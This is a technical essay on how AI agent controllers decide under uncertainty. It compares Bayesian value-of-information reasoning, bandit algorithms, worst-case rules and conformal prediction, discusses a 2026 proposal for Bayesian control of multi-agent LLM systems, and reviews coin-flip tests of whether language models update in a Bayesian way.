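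A lower learning rate slows learning, and SafeBayes did slightly worse than Bayes' rule when the model was correct. Grünwald and van Ommen also acknowledge in their supplementary material that SafeBayes cannot handle some misspecification problems. With SafeBayes, the controller that considers only 90% and 40% would still end up at 90%, but later, because it needs more hypotheses. If it started with every rate from 0% to 100% equally likely, the same 300 patches would bring its estimate to 70%.

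### The cost of calculating

A correct model may still require too much computation to use. Gregory Cooper proved in 1990 that exact inference is NP-hard in belief networks, which represent many uncertain quantities and the dependencies between them. *A combination of exact algorithms for inference on Bayesian belief networks* explains that inference time grows exponentially with network size in the worst case, although some classes of network are much easier.

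Calculating the value of information can be hard even where inference is easy. Krause and Guestrin (2014), in *Optimal Value of Information in Graphical Models*, proved that it is intractable in general, even when the observations are independent given the hidden state. With 20 yes-or-no tests, the calculation must average over more than a million combinations of results. Choosing which observations to make is harder still, though they found efficient exact methods for observations that form a chain, such as one sensor's readings over time. For a criterion based on entropy, *Near-optimal Nonmyopic Value of Information in Graphical Models* proves that no fast algorithm can guarantee more than about 63% of the best achievable value unless P = NP, which few computer scientists expect.

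An agent with one yes-or-no question, five tools and two possible results per tool avoids most of this if it looks only one call ahead, since it has just ten results to consider. But it can then miss useful combinations of calls. Suppose a patch works only if two servers run the same version of a library, and each server is equally likely to run either of two versions. Learning one server's version leaves the probability of success at 0.5, so that query has no value on its own. Learning both versions tells the agent whether the patch will work. With the earlier payoffs, the two queries together are worth 5, or 3 after subtracting 1 for each query, but an agent that looks one call ahead never makes the first query.

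Researchers in rational metareasoning reply that a computation is itself an action, which takes time and can improve decisions. *Learning to select computations* (2017) defines the value of a computation as the expected improvement in the decision from performing it and then continuing optimally, minus a penalty for all the computing involved. Russell and Wefald (1989), in *On Optimal Game-Tree Search Using Rational Meta-Reasoning*, applied a one-step version of this idea to the game Othello. Their program soundly beat a standard search program that evaluated positions in the same way, and it examined significantly fewer positions. It won even though they had shown that the one-step simplification is not valid in general.

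*Selecting Computations* (Hay, Russell and colleagues, 2014) shows that the one-step rule's only stopping error is to stop too early, because the optimal policy also continues whenever the rule recommends another computation. The paper also proves that the optimal policy's average number of computations is at most the value of perfect information divided by the cost of one computation. In the patch example, knowing for certain whether the patch works is worth 6 to an agent with a belief of 0.6. If every test costs 1, the agent should run at most six on average, however many are available.

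Deciding what to compute also takes computation, and Russell and Subramanian observed in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* that this decision is often harder than the original one. They proposed judging whole programs instead of single decisions. A program is bounded-optimal if no other program that can run on the same machine would do better in its environment. A chess program that always finds the right move but takes 10^50 times too long fails this standard. The designer can do the optimising in advance, as Russell and Subramanian did for a simple model of a mail-sorting facility.

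Bounded optimality answers the objection about computation, but it requires substantial concessions. Programs no longer have to calculate expected utility, though it remains the standard for comparing them. The designer also has to know the environment well enough to make that comparison.

### The choice of prior and payoffs

In the patch example, the agent's best plan was to test first, given a belief of 0.6 and a penalty of 20 for submitting a wrong patch. If the penalty were below 5, the agent should submit without testing. If the penalty were above 55, the agent should hand the patch over, even though a test is available. So people who agree about the probabilities may still disagree about whether the agent should act.

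The prior matters most when there is little data. Suppose a new tool succeeds on 5 of its first 10 calls. A controller that started with every success rate equally likely now estimates the tool's success rate at 50%. Another controller, which counted an older tool's 90 successes in 100 calls as if they were the new tool's own, estimates 86%. After 500 successes in 1,000 calls, the estimates are 50% and 54%, but few tools get 1,000 calls before someone has to decide whether to rely on them.

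Papamarkou and colleagues suggest taking priors from historical frequencies or expert defaults, and treating utilities as uncertain quantities that the controller can learn from feedback. Learning from feedback works less well for rare disasters, which produce little of it. More generally, a procedure without explicit payoffs still makes a trade-off. A developer who writes "test, then submit only after a pass" into a controller has chosen a rule that, at a belief of 0.6, is best only for penalties between 5 and 55.

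### Bandits, worst cases and trial and error

The rival procedures use either no prior or more than one. To compare them, suppose an agent has two tools for ten similar tasks on one project. Tool A earns 0.6 on every task. Tool B is new, and earns 1 on every task if it is compatible with the project and 0 if it isn't. The agent sees what it earned after each task.

A Bayesian agent compares two plans. Always using A earns 6. Trying B first earns 10 if B is compatible. If it is not, the agent earns nothing on the first task, switches to A and finishes with 5.4. Trying B first is therefore better if the agent's prior probability of compatibility is above 0.13. If only one task were left, the prior would have to be above 0.6, because the agent could not use what it learned on later tasks.

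Bandit algorithms, which take their name from slot machines, are designed for repeated choices among options with unknown payoffs. UCB1, which Auer and colleagues published in 2002, tries each option once and then always picks the one with the highest score:

average payoff so far + √(2 ln t / n)

Here t is the total number of choices so far, and n is the number of times the algorithm has picked that option. The second term favors options with little data. If payoffs lie in a known range and their averages stay fixed, UCB1's expected loss compared with always using the best option grows only with the logarithm of the number of tasks. Ten tasks are too few for this slow growth to help much. If B is incompatible, UCB1 still uses it three times and earns 4.2. If B is compatible, UCB1 uses A three times and earns 8.8.

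UCB1 also has no rule for when to stop investigating, and an agent that runs tests before making a decision needs one. Hay and colleagues explain that bandit algorithms assume every trial has real consequences, as when an agent assigns a whole task to a tool, whereas a test before submission only informs a later choice. They showed that, for problems of this second kind, scoring each option separately may not identify the best one to investigate. In their example, the best option to inspect first depends on the value of a fallback. One option is worth −1.5 or 1.5 with equal probability, another is worth 0.25 or 1.75 with equal probability, and inspecting either subtracts 0.2 from the payoff. If the fallback is worth 0, the agent should start with the first option, which gives an expected net value of 1.05, compared with 1.01 for starting with the second. If the fallback is worth 1, it should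 start with the second option, which gives 1.20, compared with 1.14 for starting with the first.

Adversarial bandit algorithms, such as Exp3, allow payoffs to change over time. Exp3 keeps a weight for each tool and chooses at random, favouring tools with larger weights. A good result raises a tool's weight, by more if the tool was unlikely to be picked. With K tools, T tasks and payoffs between 0 and 1, one version of Exp3 has an expected shortfall of at most √(2TK ln K) against the best single tool, even if an opponent fixed all the payoffs in advance. For two tools and 10,000 tasks, this bound is about 167, or less than 2% of the maximum payoff. For ten tasks it is 5.3, more than half the maximum, so the agent has almost no guarantee.

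Worst-case rules need a list of what could happen but no probabilities. Maximin picks the plan with the best guaranteed payoff. Here that plan is always using A, which earns 6 whatever B is like. Minimax regret picks the plan whose largest possible shortfall from the best choice in hindsight is smallest. Always using A could fall short by as much as 4, and trying B first by at most 0.6, so this rule favors trying B first. The answer here depends on which rule is used, much as a Bayesian's answer depends on the prior.

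An agent using imprecise probabilities works with a range of priors. One common rule ranks plans by their lowest expected payoff in the range. If the probability that B is compatible lies between 0.05 and 0.4, the agent chooses A, because trying B is worth only 5.63 at the bottom of the range. If the range starts at 0.15 instead, the agent tries B, which is then worth at least 6.09. The rule guarantees a minimum expected payoff for every prior in the range, but someone still has to choose the range's limits.

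Reinforcement learning adjusts a policy by trial and error to raise its average reward. If B is compatible with 20% of the training projects, trying B first gives an average reward of 6.32, compared with 6 for always using A. An algorithm would need about 130 training projects before this difference was twice its standard error. Simple methods that store a value for each action in each situation converge on the best policy if they try every such combination often enough, but large neural networks have no such general guarantee.

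Like the fixed testing rule, the trained policy contains no estimate to revise. If B turns out to be compatible with only 5% of new projects, the agent keeps trying it until someone retrains the policy, unless the agent has learned to adapt from its own history.

### Conformal prediction and requests for help

Conformal prediction turns a model's confidence into a set of options that contains the right one with a chosen probability. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) used it to decide when a robot should consult a person. In its system, KnowNo, a language model proposes four possible next actions, the software adds "an option not listed here", and the model assigns a probability to each of the five. The robot acts if the conformal set contains one option and asks a person to choose if it contains more.

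The software calculates the threshold for the set from N earlier scenarios in which people have labelled the right option. Each scenario's score is 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the right option. To keep the failure rate at or below ε, the software sorts the scores from low to high and takes the one at position ⌈(N + 1)(1 − ε)⌉, called q̂. In a new scenario, the set contains every option that the model gives a probability of at least 1 − q̂.

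With 400 scenarios and a target of 85%, q̂ is the 341st smallest score. If that score is 0.8, the set contains every option with a probability of at least 0.2. A robot told to put "the bowl" in a microwave might give 0.55 to the plastic bowl and 0.35 to the metal one. Both are in the set, so the robot asks which bowl to use.

The guarantee assumes that the new scenario is exchangeable with the 400 old ones, meaning that every order of the 401 scenarios is equally likely. Its score is then equally likely to have any rank among the 401, so the chance that it ranks 341st or lower is at least 341/401, just over 85%. The guarantee does not require the model's probabilities to be accurate, but if they are poor, the sets become larger and the robot asks for help more often. In Ren and colleagues' experiments, KnowNo needed 10% to 24% less help than the methods they compared it with.

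The 85% is an average over scenarios. *From Debate to Decision* (2026), which applies conformal sets to debates between language models, notes that coverage may be lower for a particular subgroup, such as hard questions. Coverage leads to success only if the person also answers correctly. The calculation does not account for the harm from a mistake or the burden of asking a question. Unless someone set separate targets, a robot would have the same 15% allowance for fetching the wrong cup as for starting a fire.

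When an agent takes several steps, its action at each step affects what it sees at the next, so later situations are not independent draws from the same distribution as the calibration data. The single-step guarantee then no longer applies.

Even if every step did have 95% coverage, coverage for a whole ten-step task would be about 60% if the errors were independent, and could be as low as 50% if they never occurred together. A designer can guarantee 95% for the whole task, however the errors are related, by requiring 99.5% at each step (a Bonferroni correction). *Post-Hoc Trajectory-Risk Certification for Modular LLM-Based Security Agents* (2026) points out that this is more cautious than necessary when errors tend to occur together, as they do when steps share inputs and a language model. A robot that asks for help would then ask more questions than it needs to.

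Ren and colleagues handled multi-step tasks by treating each whole task as one data point. For each calibration task, they took the lowest probability that the model gave to the right option at any step. They then calibrated a threshold on those minimums and applied it at every step of new tasks. The guarantee covers the whole task if new tasks come from the same distribution as the calibration tasks, but not if the agent moves to a different kind of work. The guarantee in *From Debate to Decision* applies to a round fixed in advance, so it does not cover an agent that keeps consulting models until only one option is left.

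*Black-Box Reliability Certification for AI Agents via Self-Consistency Sampling and Conformal Calibration* (2026) estimates confidence by asking a model the same question repeatedly. Dependence between the answers does not affect coverage, which requires only that the calibration questions and the new question be exchangeable, but it can make the prediction sets larger.

### The procedures compared

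In the two-tool problem, suppose the agent can also ask a person, before the first task and at a cost of 1, whether B is currently compatible. A conformal agent gives B a 0.2 probability of being the better tool. Its threshold is 0.1, so its set contains both tools and it asks. The table gives total earnings over ten tasks. In the third column, an update makes B compatible from the third task onward. The last column gives the average when B is compatible with 20% of projects and its compatibility never changes.

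| Procedure | B compatible | B incompatible | B compatible from task 3 | Average at 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian, prior 0.2: try B first | 10 | 5.4 | 5.4 | 6.32 |
| Maximin: always use A | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| UCB1, starting with A | 8.8 | 4.2 | 7.4 | 5.12 |
| Conformal: ask, then use the better tool | 9 | 5 | 5 | 5.8 |

The Bayesian agent has the best average, as it must when its prior matches the real frequency and its hypotheses include the truth. But it beats always using A by only 0.32, and this advantage disappears if B is compatible with fewer than 13% of projects. A developer who has no record of similar projects, or who can't accept a result below 6, has a good reason to choose maximin.

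The Bayesian agent's model was misspecified for the update in the third column. It assumed that compatibility never changes, so one failure reduced the agent's probability for B to zero and it never tried B again. UCB1 went back to B on the fifth task and earned 2 more in total. UCB1's guarantee does not cover changing payoffs, so a developer who expects changes and has thousands of tasks would do better with an adversarial algorithm. A Bayesian agent could also return to B if its model allowed for updates, but the model would then need a probability for them. With thousands of tasks and steady payoffs, UCB1's early exploration would lower the average payoff per task only slightly, and UCB1 would need no prior. Reinforcement learning suits a developer who can run many realistic practice projects before deployment.

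Conformal prediction is most useful when a person can answer reliably and the developer wants to limit how often the agent fails without trusting its stated probabilities. In this problem, an agent using it asks a question that costs more than it is worth on average. If the question cost less than 0.48, asking would beat trying B, and a Bayesian agent with a prior of 0.2 would ask too.

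## The proposal to put Bayesian updating in the controlling software

In May 2026, Papamarkou and 29 colleagues proposed leaving the language models in an agent system unchanged and keeping explicit probabilities about the task in the controller. The controller updates these probabilities using each message from a model, tool or person as evidence, and makes another call only if the expected benefit exceeds the cost. Their position paper includes worked designs but no experiments.

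The version for ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference, is titled *Agentic AI systems should be making Bayes-consistent decisions*. Wald's theorem shows that a fixed rule can make such decisions without containing a probability, but the proposed design also includes an explicit belief. Papamarkou and colleagues accept that many reinforcement learning methods work without one. They argue that an explicit belief is a feasible approach when an agent lacks knowledge and some of its possible mistakes are worse than others, and that it forces developers to state how the system decides.

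### Why they leave the model alone

A Bayesian language model, in the proposal's sense, would hold a probability distribution over its parameters, the billions of numbers that training adjusts, and average its predictions over that distribution. For a large model, this takes too much computation to be practical. A common approximation trains several networks and compares their predictions, which multiplies the computation needed for both training and use.

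Papamarkou and colleagues also doubt that the result would measure the right thing. Rearranging the units inside a network changes its parameters but not its predictions, so many different parameter settings may differ little in what they predict. They cite evidence that disagreement between networks shrinks as models grow, which would make a large model look better informed than it is. They also cite a 2020 finding by Wenzel and colleagues that sampling from the parameter distribution gave worse predictions than using a single setting, though later work linked this partly to data augmentation and misspecified likelihoods.

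Existing language models also do not reliably update as Bayes' rule requires, although some small networks trained on simulated data come very close. Even networks built to be Bayesian can fail to update correctly, because their approximations may cause them to forget earlier data.

Better methods could remove all of these obstacles, but one argument would still hold. Even a perfectly Bayesian language model would leave the controller with a decision to make, because a distribution over the model's parameters does not include the price of a test or the harm from a wrong patch. Papamarkou and colleagues concede that miscalibrated models could hamper the controller that relies on them.

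### How the controller updates

Their first case is a coding assistant made of several agents. One writes code, one retrieves examples, one checks for security problems and one runs unit tests. The controller tracks a single unknown, Y, which is 1 if the candidate code passes all its tests and 0 if it fails any. When agent i sends message z_t, the controller updates its belief from r_{t−1} to r_t:

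r_t(y) ∝ r_{t−1}(y) × p_i(z_t | y)^α_i

The ∝ means that the controller rescales the results to sum to 1. The observation model p_i(z_t | y) gives the probability of this message from agent i if y is the true outcome. The exponent α_i controls how much the message counts, which statisticians call likelihood tempering. It works like the learning rate in SafeBayes, except that each source has its own. With an exponent of 1, a passed test in the patch example moves the belief from 0.6 to 0.87 as before, and a smaller exponent moves it less.

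For a test with two possible results, the observation model needs only two numbers, the pass rates for correct and for wrong code. The developer can estimate each rate by counting passes and fails. Papamarkou, Smirnov and colleagues (2026) built such a controller in *Bayesian Control for Coding Agents*. They added one imaginary pass and one imaginary fail to the results for each rate, so that a small sample could not produce an estimate of 0 or 1. If 89 of 98 correct programs passed, the estimate would be 90/100, or 0.9.

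The likelihood of a written code review is harder to estimate, because the exact wording is unlikely to occur twice. In the position paper's solution, a developer uses past tasks to train a statistical model q_i(y | z) that predicts the outcome from the message, then divides its prediction by the base rate p_0(y). By Bayes' rule, this ratio is proportional to the likelihood. For a passed test, q_i gives a probability of 0.871 that the code is correct and 0.129 that it is wrong. Dividing these by base rates of 0.6 and 0.4 gives 1.45 and 0.32. The first is 4.5 times the second, which matches the ratio of the original likelihoods, 0.9 and 0.2.

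The base rate must come from the tasks on which the developer trained q, but the position paper uses the same symbol for this base rate and the controller's prior. Suppose the controller moves to a project where only 30% of patches are correct. A pass should then raise its belief that a patch is correct from 0.3 to 0.66. If the controller divides by 0.3 instead of the original 0.6, the prior cancels out and the belief rises to 0.87, as it did before.

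The controller uses value of information to decide when to stop, then returns the code or hands the task to a person. Users would see only simple settings, such as a confidence threshold. Choosing a threshold still implies a judgement about payoffs, since a user who allows submission only above 0.9 treats a wrong patch as nine times as bad as a correct one is good.

The update equation covers new evidence about one piece of code. When the coding model rewrites a patch, Y refers to a different program, and the old belief no longer applies. Papamarkou, Smirnov and colleagues handle this with two more estimated quantities, the probability that a rewrite fixes wrong code and the probability that it breaks correct code:

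new belief = b × (1 − P(break)) + (1 − b) × P(fix)

Here b is the belief before the rewrite. In the patch example, the belief was 0.16 after a failed test. If a rewrite fixes 30% of wrong patches and breaks 10% of correct ones, the belief rises to 0.39 before anyone has tested the new version, just above the 0.38 at which a test becomes worth running.

### Diagnosing an outage

In the second case, specialised agents investigate why an online service failed. One inspects logs, another reviews recent code changes and a third summarises how the service was running. The unknown is now a hypothesis H with three possible values: a memory leak, a race condition (a bug that depends on the order in which simultaneous operations finish) or a change in another company's software interface. The update equation stays the same, with H in place of Y.

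Suppose the controller starts with probabilities of 0.4 for a leak, 0.4 for a race condition and 0.2 for an interface change. The log agent reports that errors began right after last night's release. The controller's observation model gives this message a probability of 0.6 under either of the first two causes and 0.1 under the third. Multiplying each starting probability by the matching message probability, then rescaling so the results sum to 1, gives 0.48, 0.48 and 0.04.

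Papamarkou and colleagues offer two stopping rules. Under the simpler rule, the controller stops querying when a single hypothesis passes a confidence threshold. With a threshold of 0.9, it would keep querying. The more general rule compares actions by expected utility. If undoing the release would fix both a leak and a race condition, the controller can act immediately with a 96% chance of restoring the service, and a query that only distinguishes between those two causes would not help restore it.

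The user supplies the list of hypotheses, which must be mutually exclusive. If an expired security certificate caused the outage, or a leak and a race condition caused it together, the correct answer is not on the list, and the controller may become confident in a wrong one.

### Learning whom to ask

In the third case, requests arrive one after another, such as questions to a support assistant that can call a coding agent, a retrieval agent or a data-analysis agent. The unknown is each agent's competence, which the controller learns across tasks. For each agent, the controller keeps a distribution over parameters ψ_i, which determine how likely the agent is to succeed on a request with given features. It updates that distribution after each observed success or failure.

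The controller can choose an agent by Thompson sampling, a method from 1933. It draws one random value of ψ_i for each agent from the current distributions, then picks the agent that would be best if those values were true. An agent with a short record has a wide distribution, so its value is occasionally high enough for the controller to pick it.

Suppose tool A has succeeded on 90 of 100 requests, tool B is new, all requests are alike, and the controller started with a uniform prior over each tool's success rate. Thompson sampling sends the next request to B with about 11% probability. If B succeeds on its first request, this rises to 20%. If B fails, it drops to about 1%. No one has to set an exploration rate, and the probability of choosing B keeps changing as its record grows.

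Papamarkou and colleagues describe Thompson sampling as Bayes-optimal in classical settings, which is too strong. If only one request remains, nothing learned from it can help later. The Bayesian choice is then A, which has an estimated success rate of 0.89 against 0.5 for B, yet Thompson sampling still picks B 11% of the time. It is an approximation that takes little compute and works well over many tasks.

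### Evidence that repeats itself

The update equation multiplies the likelihoods of successive messages, which is valid only if the messages are independent given the outcome. Calls to the same language model share its training and often a prompt, so their outputs tend to contain the same mistakes. Papamarkou and colleagues present tempering as one remedy.

If a test always gives the same result on the same patch, a second pass adds no information, so the belief should stay at 0.87. A controller that treats the two passes as independent multiplies the odds by 4.5 twice and reaches 0.97. Raising each factor of 4.5 to the power ½ makes the two passes count as one and brings the belief back to 0.87.

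| Passes seen | Exponent 1 | Exponent ½ | Correct if later passes only repeat the first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.87 | 0.76 | 0.87 |
| 2 | 0.97 | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| 3 | 0.99 | 0.93 | 0.87 |

If the penalty for a wrong patch is 20, the false 0.97 does limited harm, since the controller should submit at 0.87 anyway. It may skip an independent test when running one first would have been slightly better than submitting at once. If the penalty is 100, the controller should submit only if its belief is at least 0.91. The controller that counted the pass twice calculates an expected gain of 6.5 and submits, but on average it loses 4.2.

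As the table shows, an exponent of ½ is right only after two passes. It leaves the controller's belief that the patch is correct too low after one pass and too high after three. Papamarkou and colleagues also suggest a more exact remedy, letting the observation model depend on what has already happened. Once the test has passed, a second pass is certain whether the patch is correct or wrong, so both likelihoods are 1 and the belief does not change.

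That remedy requires the controller to store the sources of its belief. The proposal also recommends replacing the growing history with a compact belief, to save memory and computing time, but a controller that stored only a probability, such as 0.87, could not detect a repeated test. Papamarkou, Smirnov and colleagues therefore include in the controller's state a record of which checkers it has already consulted.

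Overlap is harder to measure when agents read each other's messages. Lin and colleagues point out that any number of perfectly correlated votes provides only as much evidence as one vote. They describe a method by Huang and colleagues (2026) that estimates whether each agent would have voted differently without seeing its neighbours' messages, and discounts the votes that would have changed. A controller could use these estimates to set its exponents.

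### Weights from track records

The position paper suggests a different way to set the exponents, based on each agent's record. The controller adds up an agent's log-loss over past tasks, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that q_i gave to the outcome that occurred. With L_i for this total, the exponents are:

α_i = α_max × exp(−βL_i) / Σ_j exp(−βL_j)

The developer chooses β, which sets how sharply the weights respond to the record, and α_max, which sets their total.

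If n agents are equally reliable, each gets weight α_max/n. With α_max = 1 and six truly independent tests like the one in the patch example, each test gets weight 1/6. If all six pass, the belief should exceed 0.999, but the weighted update gives only 0.87, the same as an unweighted update on one passing test. If the controller runs just one of the six and it passes, the belief reaches only 0.66. This is below the threshold of 2/3, so a controller that stopped there would hand over a patch it should submit, only because five other tests were available.

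Setting α_max to 6 would restore full weight to each test, but six copies of one test would then also count as six independent tests. The formula cannot distinguish copies from independent tests because it uses each agent's record separately, and a copy has the same record as an independent test of equal quality.

The formula has two further faults. Because L_i is a total, an agent accumulates more loss as it handles more tasks. If one agent has handled 100 tasks with an average loss of 0.3 and another has handled 10 with an average of 0.6, then with β = 0.1 the first agent gets only 8% of the weight despite its lower average loss. Using average loss would avoid this. The formula also penalises weak evidence even when the observation model already describes it correctly. A reviewer that approves 60% of correct patches and 40% of wrong ones has a poor log-loss, but Bayes' rule already gives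 its approval little influence. In the tests by Papamarkou, Smirnov and colleagues, a syntax check passed correct and wrong programs at nearly the same rate on several benchmarks, and it had little effect on their controller even without an exponent.

Papamarkou and colleagues offer the formula only as an example and also mention tuning the exponents on held-out tasks. Tuning is the better option if the developer fits all the exponents together, which amounts to a logistic regression of outcomes on the log-likelihood ratios. The fitted exponents would each be near 1 for independent tests and would sum to about 1 for copies of one test.

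### Prompting, fixed workflows and other decision theories

Most current agents have no such controller. Their developers rely on prompts and handwritten workflows, and Papamarkou and colleagues concede that these work well, especially on short or low-stakes tasks where someone can easily correct a failure. They also see little evidence that the lack of explicit probabilities limits these agents. But they argue that handwritten workflows become hard to design as tasks get longer, tools multiply, evidence overlaps and mistakes do more harm.

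This reply is a prediction that the position paper doesn't support with measurements. As the patch example showed, calculating probabilities helps only if they vary enough to change which rule is best. In the study by Papamarkou, Smirnov and colleagues, the share of programs correct at the first attempt ranged from 5% to 96%, depending on the language model and the benchmark. With the payoffs of the patch example, the agent should hand over at 5% and submit untested at 96%. A developer could still write a separate rule for each model and kind of task. The study also found that simple rules did as well when full verification took few resources or one test was nearly conclusive.

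The other critics accept that the controller makes decisions under uncertainty but prefer bandit algorithms, worst-case methods or reinforcement learning. Papamarkou and colleagues answer that Bayesian decision theory is better when the controller must weigh the cost of information, abstain or call in a person, because such trade-offs are hard to express in terms of rewards or worst cases alone. That overstates the difference. *Conformal Constrained Policy Optimization for Cost-Effective LLM Agents* (2025) learns a policy for choosing between a cheap model and a more capable, expensive one. The policy minimises fees while aiming to guarantee that the set of answers includes the right one at a chosen rate. So a method that specifies a coverage rate, rather than a payoff for each outcome, can also decide when an expensive call is justified.

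### What moves into the observation model

Papamarkou and colleagues discuss four limitations. One is that a small, explicit belief may look artificially simple next to the models' vast, opaque computation. They reply that the theory constrains only how the system selects actions. AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go, also has complex internals but ultimately selects one of the available moves. Another limitation is that users may learn less from a few probabilities than from an agent's written reasons. They propose showing users both.

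The third is the computation needed to calculate the value of information, for which they propose looking one step ahead or training a model to predict the benefit of a call. They also suggest comparing a call's cost with the expected fall in uncertainty. The last shortcut can go wrong. In the outage example, it would favour a query that distinguishes the leak from the race condition, because that would remove most of the remaining uncertainty, even though the repair is the same for both.

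The most serious limitation is that someone has to choose an observation model, which determines how strongly a paragraph of text supports a hypothesis. Papamarkou and colleagues acknowledge the worry that their design just moves the problem of measuring uncertainty elsewhere. They answer that the observation model can be learned from past messages and outcomes, recalibrated as new data arrive, and tempered when it is doubtful.

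The design does move the problem, but for some tools this makes it much easier to handle. A test runner needs two pass rates, one for correct patches and one for wrong ones. A pass rate of 0.2 estimated from 100 wrong patches has a standard error of 0.04. If the true rate were two standard errors higher, at 0.28, the belief after a pass should be 0.83 instead of 0.87, a difference that rarely matters. Anyone can also check the estimate against later outcomes, whereas the uncertainty inside a language model is hard to observe.

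For free text, the gain is smaller because the model q_i has to read a review or an argument and judge how likely it is to be right, which is close to the original problem. Papamarkou and colleagues suggest, as one option, asking a language model for a probability and then correcting it against outcomes, since such probabilities tend to be overconfident. The quality of the belief then depends on how well the language model's answers separate good work from bad. They also apply the outage design to debates about policy options, where no one may ever find out which option was best, and the observation model can't be learned without such outcomes.

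An observation model can also go out of date. Suppose a new coding model makes subtler mistakes, so that wrong patches pass the test 60% of the time instead of 20%. A pass should now raise the belief from 0.6 to only 0.69, but the controller will keep computing 0.87 until someone compares its beliefs with results. Papamarkou and colleagues recommend continuous calibration checks and more cautious updates when those checks detect drift. But a controller that submits only after a pass may get outcomes only for patches that passed. Those outcomes can be used to check the 0.87, but checking the 0.16 it assigns after a failure requires finding out whether some of the rejected patches would have worked.

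Lin and colleagues, who surveyed papers found by 9 July 2026, treated the proposal as a position because "no agent system in our corpus implements the design". The design they describe requires every component to report its own posterior. The position paper by Papamarkou and colleagues requires less, letting the components remain black boxes that send ordinary messages. *Bayesian Control for Coding Agents*, from June 2026, implements this less demanding version for writing code, so the survey's remark does not hold for the field as a whole.

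That implementation covers the easiest case for an observation model. Every program had a definite result from a full test suite, and every checker returned only "pass" or "fail", including a language model whose review was limited to one word. The controller used Bayes' rule without exponents and treated the checkers' results as independent given whether the program was correct. The implementation therefore did not test the proposal's methods for handling free text and overlapping evidence.

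## Experiments in which the correct probabilities are known

Papamarkou and colleagues keep the belief in the controller partly because of evidence that language models do not update by Bayes' rule. Much of that evidence comes from simple problems, such as coin flips, where researchers can calculate the correct probability and compare it with the model's. The results conflict, largely because researchers use different standards for what counts as Bayesian.

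### Learning from a prompt as inference

A language model can learn a task from a few examples in its prompt, without any change to its parameters, which is called in-context learning. Given "France: Paris, Japan: Tokyo, Australia:", it may continue with "Canberra". *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (Xie, Liang and colleagues, 2021) proposes that the model infers a hidden concept that the examples share. A document usually keeps to one subject, so a model trained to predict text benefits from working out the subject from the earlier words. Working out what a prompt's examples share takes the same skill. In this prompt, the concept could be "capitals" or "largest cities". Paris and Tokyo fit both, so a Bayesian would still give some probability to "Sydney".

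Xie and colleagues found in-context learning in small networks they had trained on artificial text. The order of the examples affected the results, and in some cases the networks did better with no examples than with a few. For most real prompts, nobody can say what the exact posterior should be, so later researchers used coin flips, for which it can be calculated.

### The martingale test

Suppose a coin has an unknown heads rate, and every rate is equally likely at first. After h heads in n flips, Bayes' rule gives a probability of (h + 1)/(n + 2) that the next flip is heads. After three heads in four flips, that is 4/6, or 0.667. Another head would raise it to 5/7, and a tail would lower it to 4/7. Weighting these by their current probabilities gives:

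2/3 × 5/7 + 1/3 × 4/7 = 2/3

A Bayesian's current prediction equals the average of its possible predictions after the next observation, weighted by their probabilities. Predictions with this property form a martingale. Suppose a model gives heads a probability of 0.667 but would move to 0.9 after a head and 0.6 after a tail. The weighted average is 0.8, so the model could raise its estimate by simulating another flip, without any new evidence about the coin.

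The same law holds in the patch example, where the agent's two possible beliefs after the test average 0.6, its belief beforehand.

For a series of flips, the law follows from exchangeability, which means that all orderings of the same results are equally probable. With the prior above, heads-heads-tails, heads-tails-heads and tails-heads-heads each have a probability of 1/12. De Finetti proved that anyone who treats an infinite sequence of flips as exchangeable makes the same predictions as a Bayesian with some prior over the heads rate. If a model fails the martingale test, its predictions therefore cannot match those of a Bayesian who ignores order, whatever the prior.

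In *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024) applied the test to Llama-2-7B, Mistral-7B and four OpenAI models from GPT-3 to GPT-4. They showed a model 50 coin flips, had it generate 25 or 100 more, and repeated this many times. They then checked whether the average generated flip stayed the same along the sequence, and whether the flips were correlated as a Bayesian predictor's would be. A model failed if its result fell outside the 95% range for a Bayesian predictor.

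Most models passed with 25 generated flips (GPT-4 was the main exception), but failures were much more common with 100. Every model tested except GPT-3.5 clearly failed when the data were numbers drawn from a bell curve. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 also failed on short text records of patients' symptoms and diagnoses. Falck and colleagues concluded that in-context learning in these models is not Bayesian.

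The test is harder to pass when sequences are long. A model with a 1% chance of going wrong at each flip has a 22% chance of going wrong within 25 flips and a 63% chance within 100. Falck and colleagues kept the sequences short partly for this reason. Length is a harder explanation to apply to the failures on the bell-curve numbers and patient records, since those sequences had only 50 and 40 generated items, respectively.

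### Coins and forgetting

Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025), in *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*, reported more favourable results for small open models, including Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. With no example flips in the prompt, every model assigned heads a higher probability than tails. Stating how often the coin landed heads did little to correct this, especially in models without instruction training, whose probability for heads mostly stayed between 60% and 80% whatever the prompt stated. Examples of actual flips had much more effect.

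To study updating, Gupta and colleagues used a coin that landed heads 75% of the time for 50 flips and 25% of the time for the next 50. They compared each model's predictions with a running count of heads and tails in which both counts shrink by a factor γ before each new flip is added:

heads count ← γ × heads count + 1 if heads, or + 0 if tails

Setting γ to 1 gives Bayes' rule for a coin that never changes. The best-fitting values ranged from 0.31 to 0.91, so the models gave recent flips more weight than older ones. After a long run of heads, one tail lowers the predicted chance of heads from nearly 1 to γ, which is 0.47 for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. With a fixed coin and the uniform prior, a Bayesian who had seen 50 heads and then a tail would still put the chance of heads at 0.96.

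Forgetting was useful here because the coin did change, and a Bayesian who allowed for changes would also discount old flips. Forgetting does not explain why models fail the martingale test. Suppose γ is 0.5 and the counts are 1.5 heads and 0.5 tails, so the prediction is 0.75. A head would move it to 0.875 and a tail to 0.375, and the average of these, weighted by their probabilities, is still 0.75. Forgetting does break exchangeability. It also limits how certain a model can become, which could explain why Falck and colleagues also found that uncertainty fell too slowly in Llama-2-7B and GPT-3.5 as they saw more flips.

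In *BayesBench*, Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026) gave models one flip per turn of a conversation, which is closer to how an agent receives results. They tested seven Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models with 3 to 70 billion parameters. The predictions usually moved in the right direction but by the wrong amount. Small models often stayed too close to 0.5, while larger ones frequently went too far towards 0 or 1. Small models could also give visibly different predictions when the same flips arrived in a single prompt instead of one per turn.

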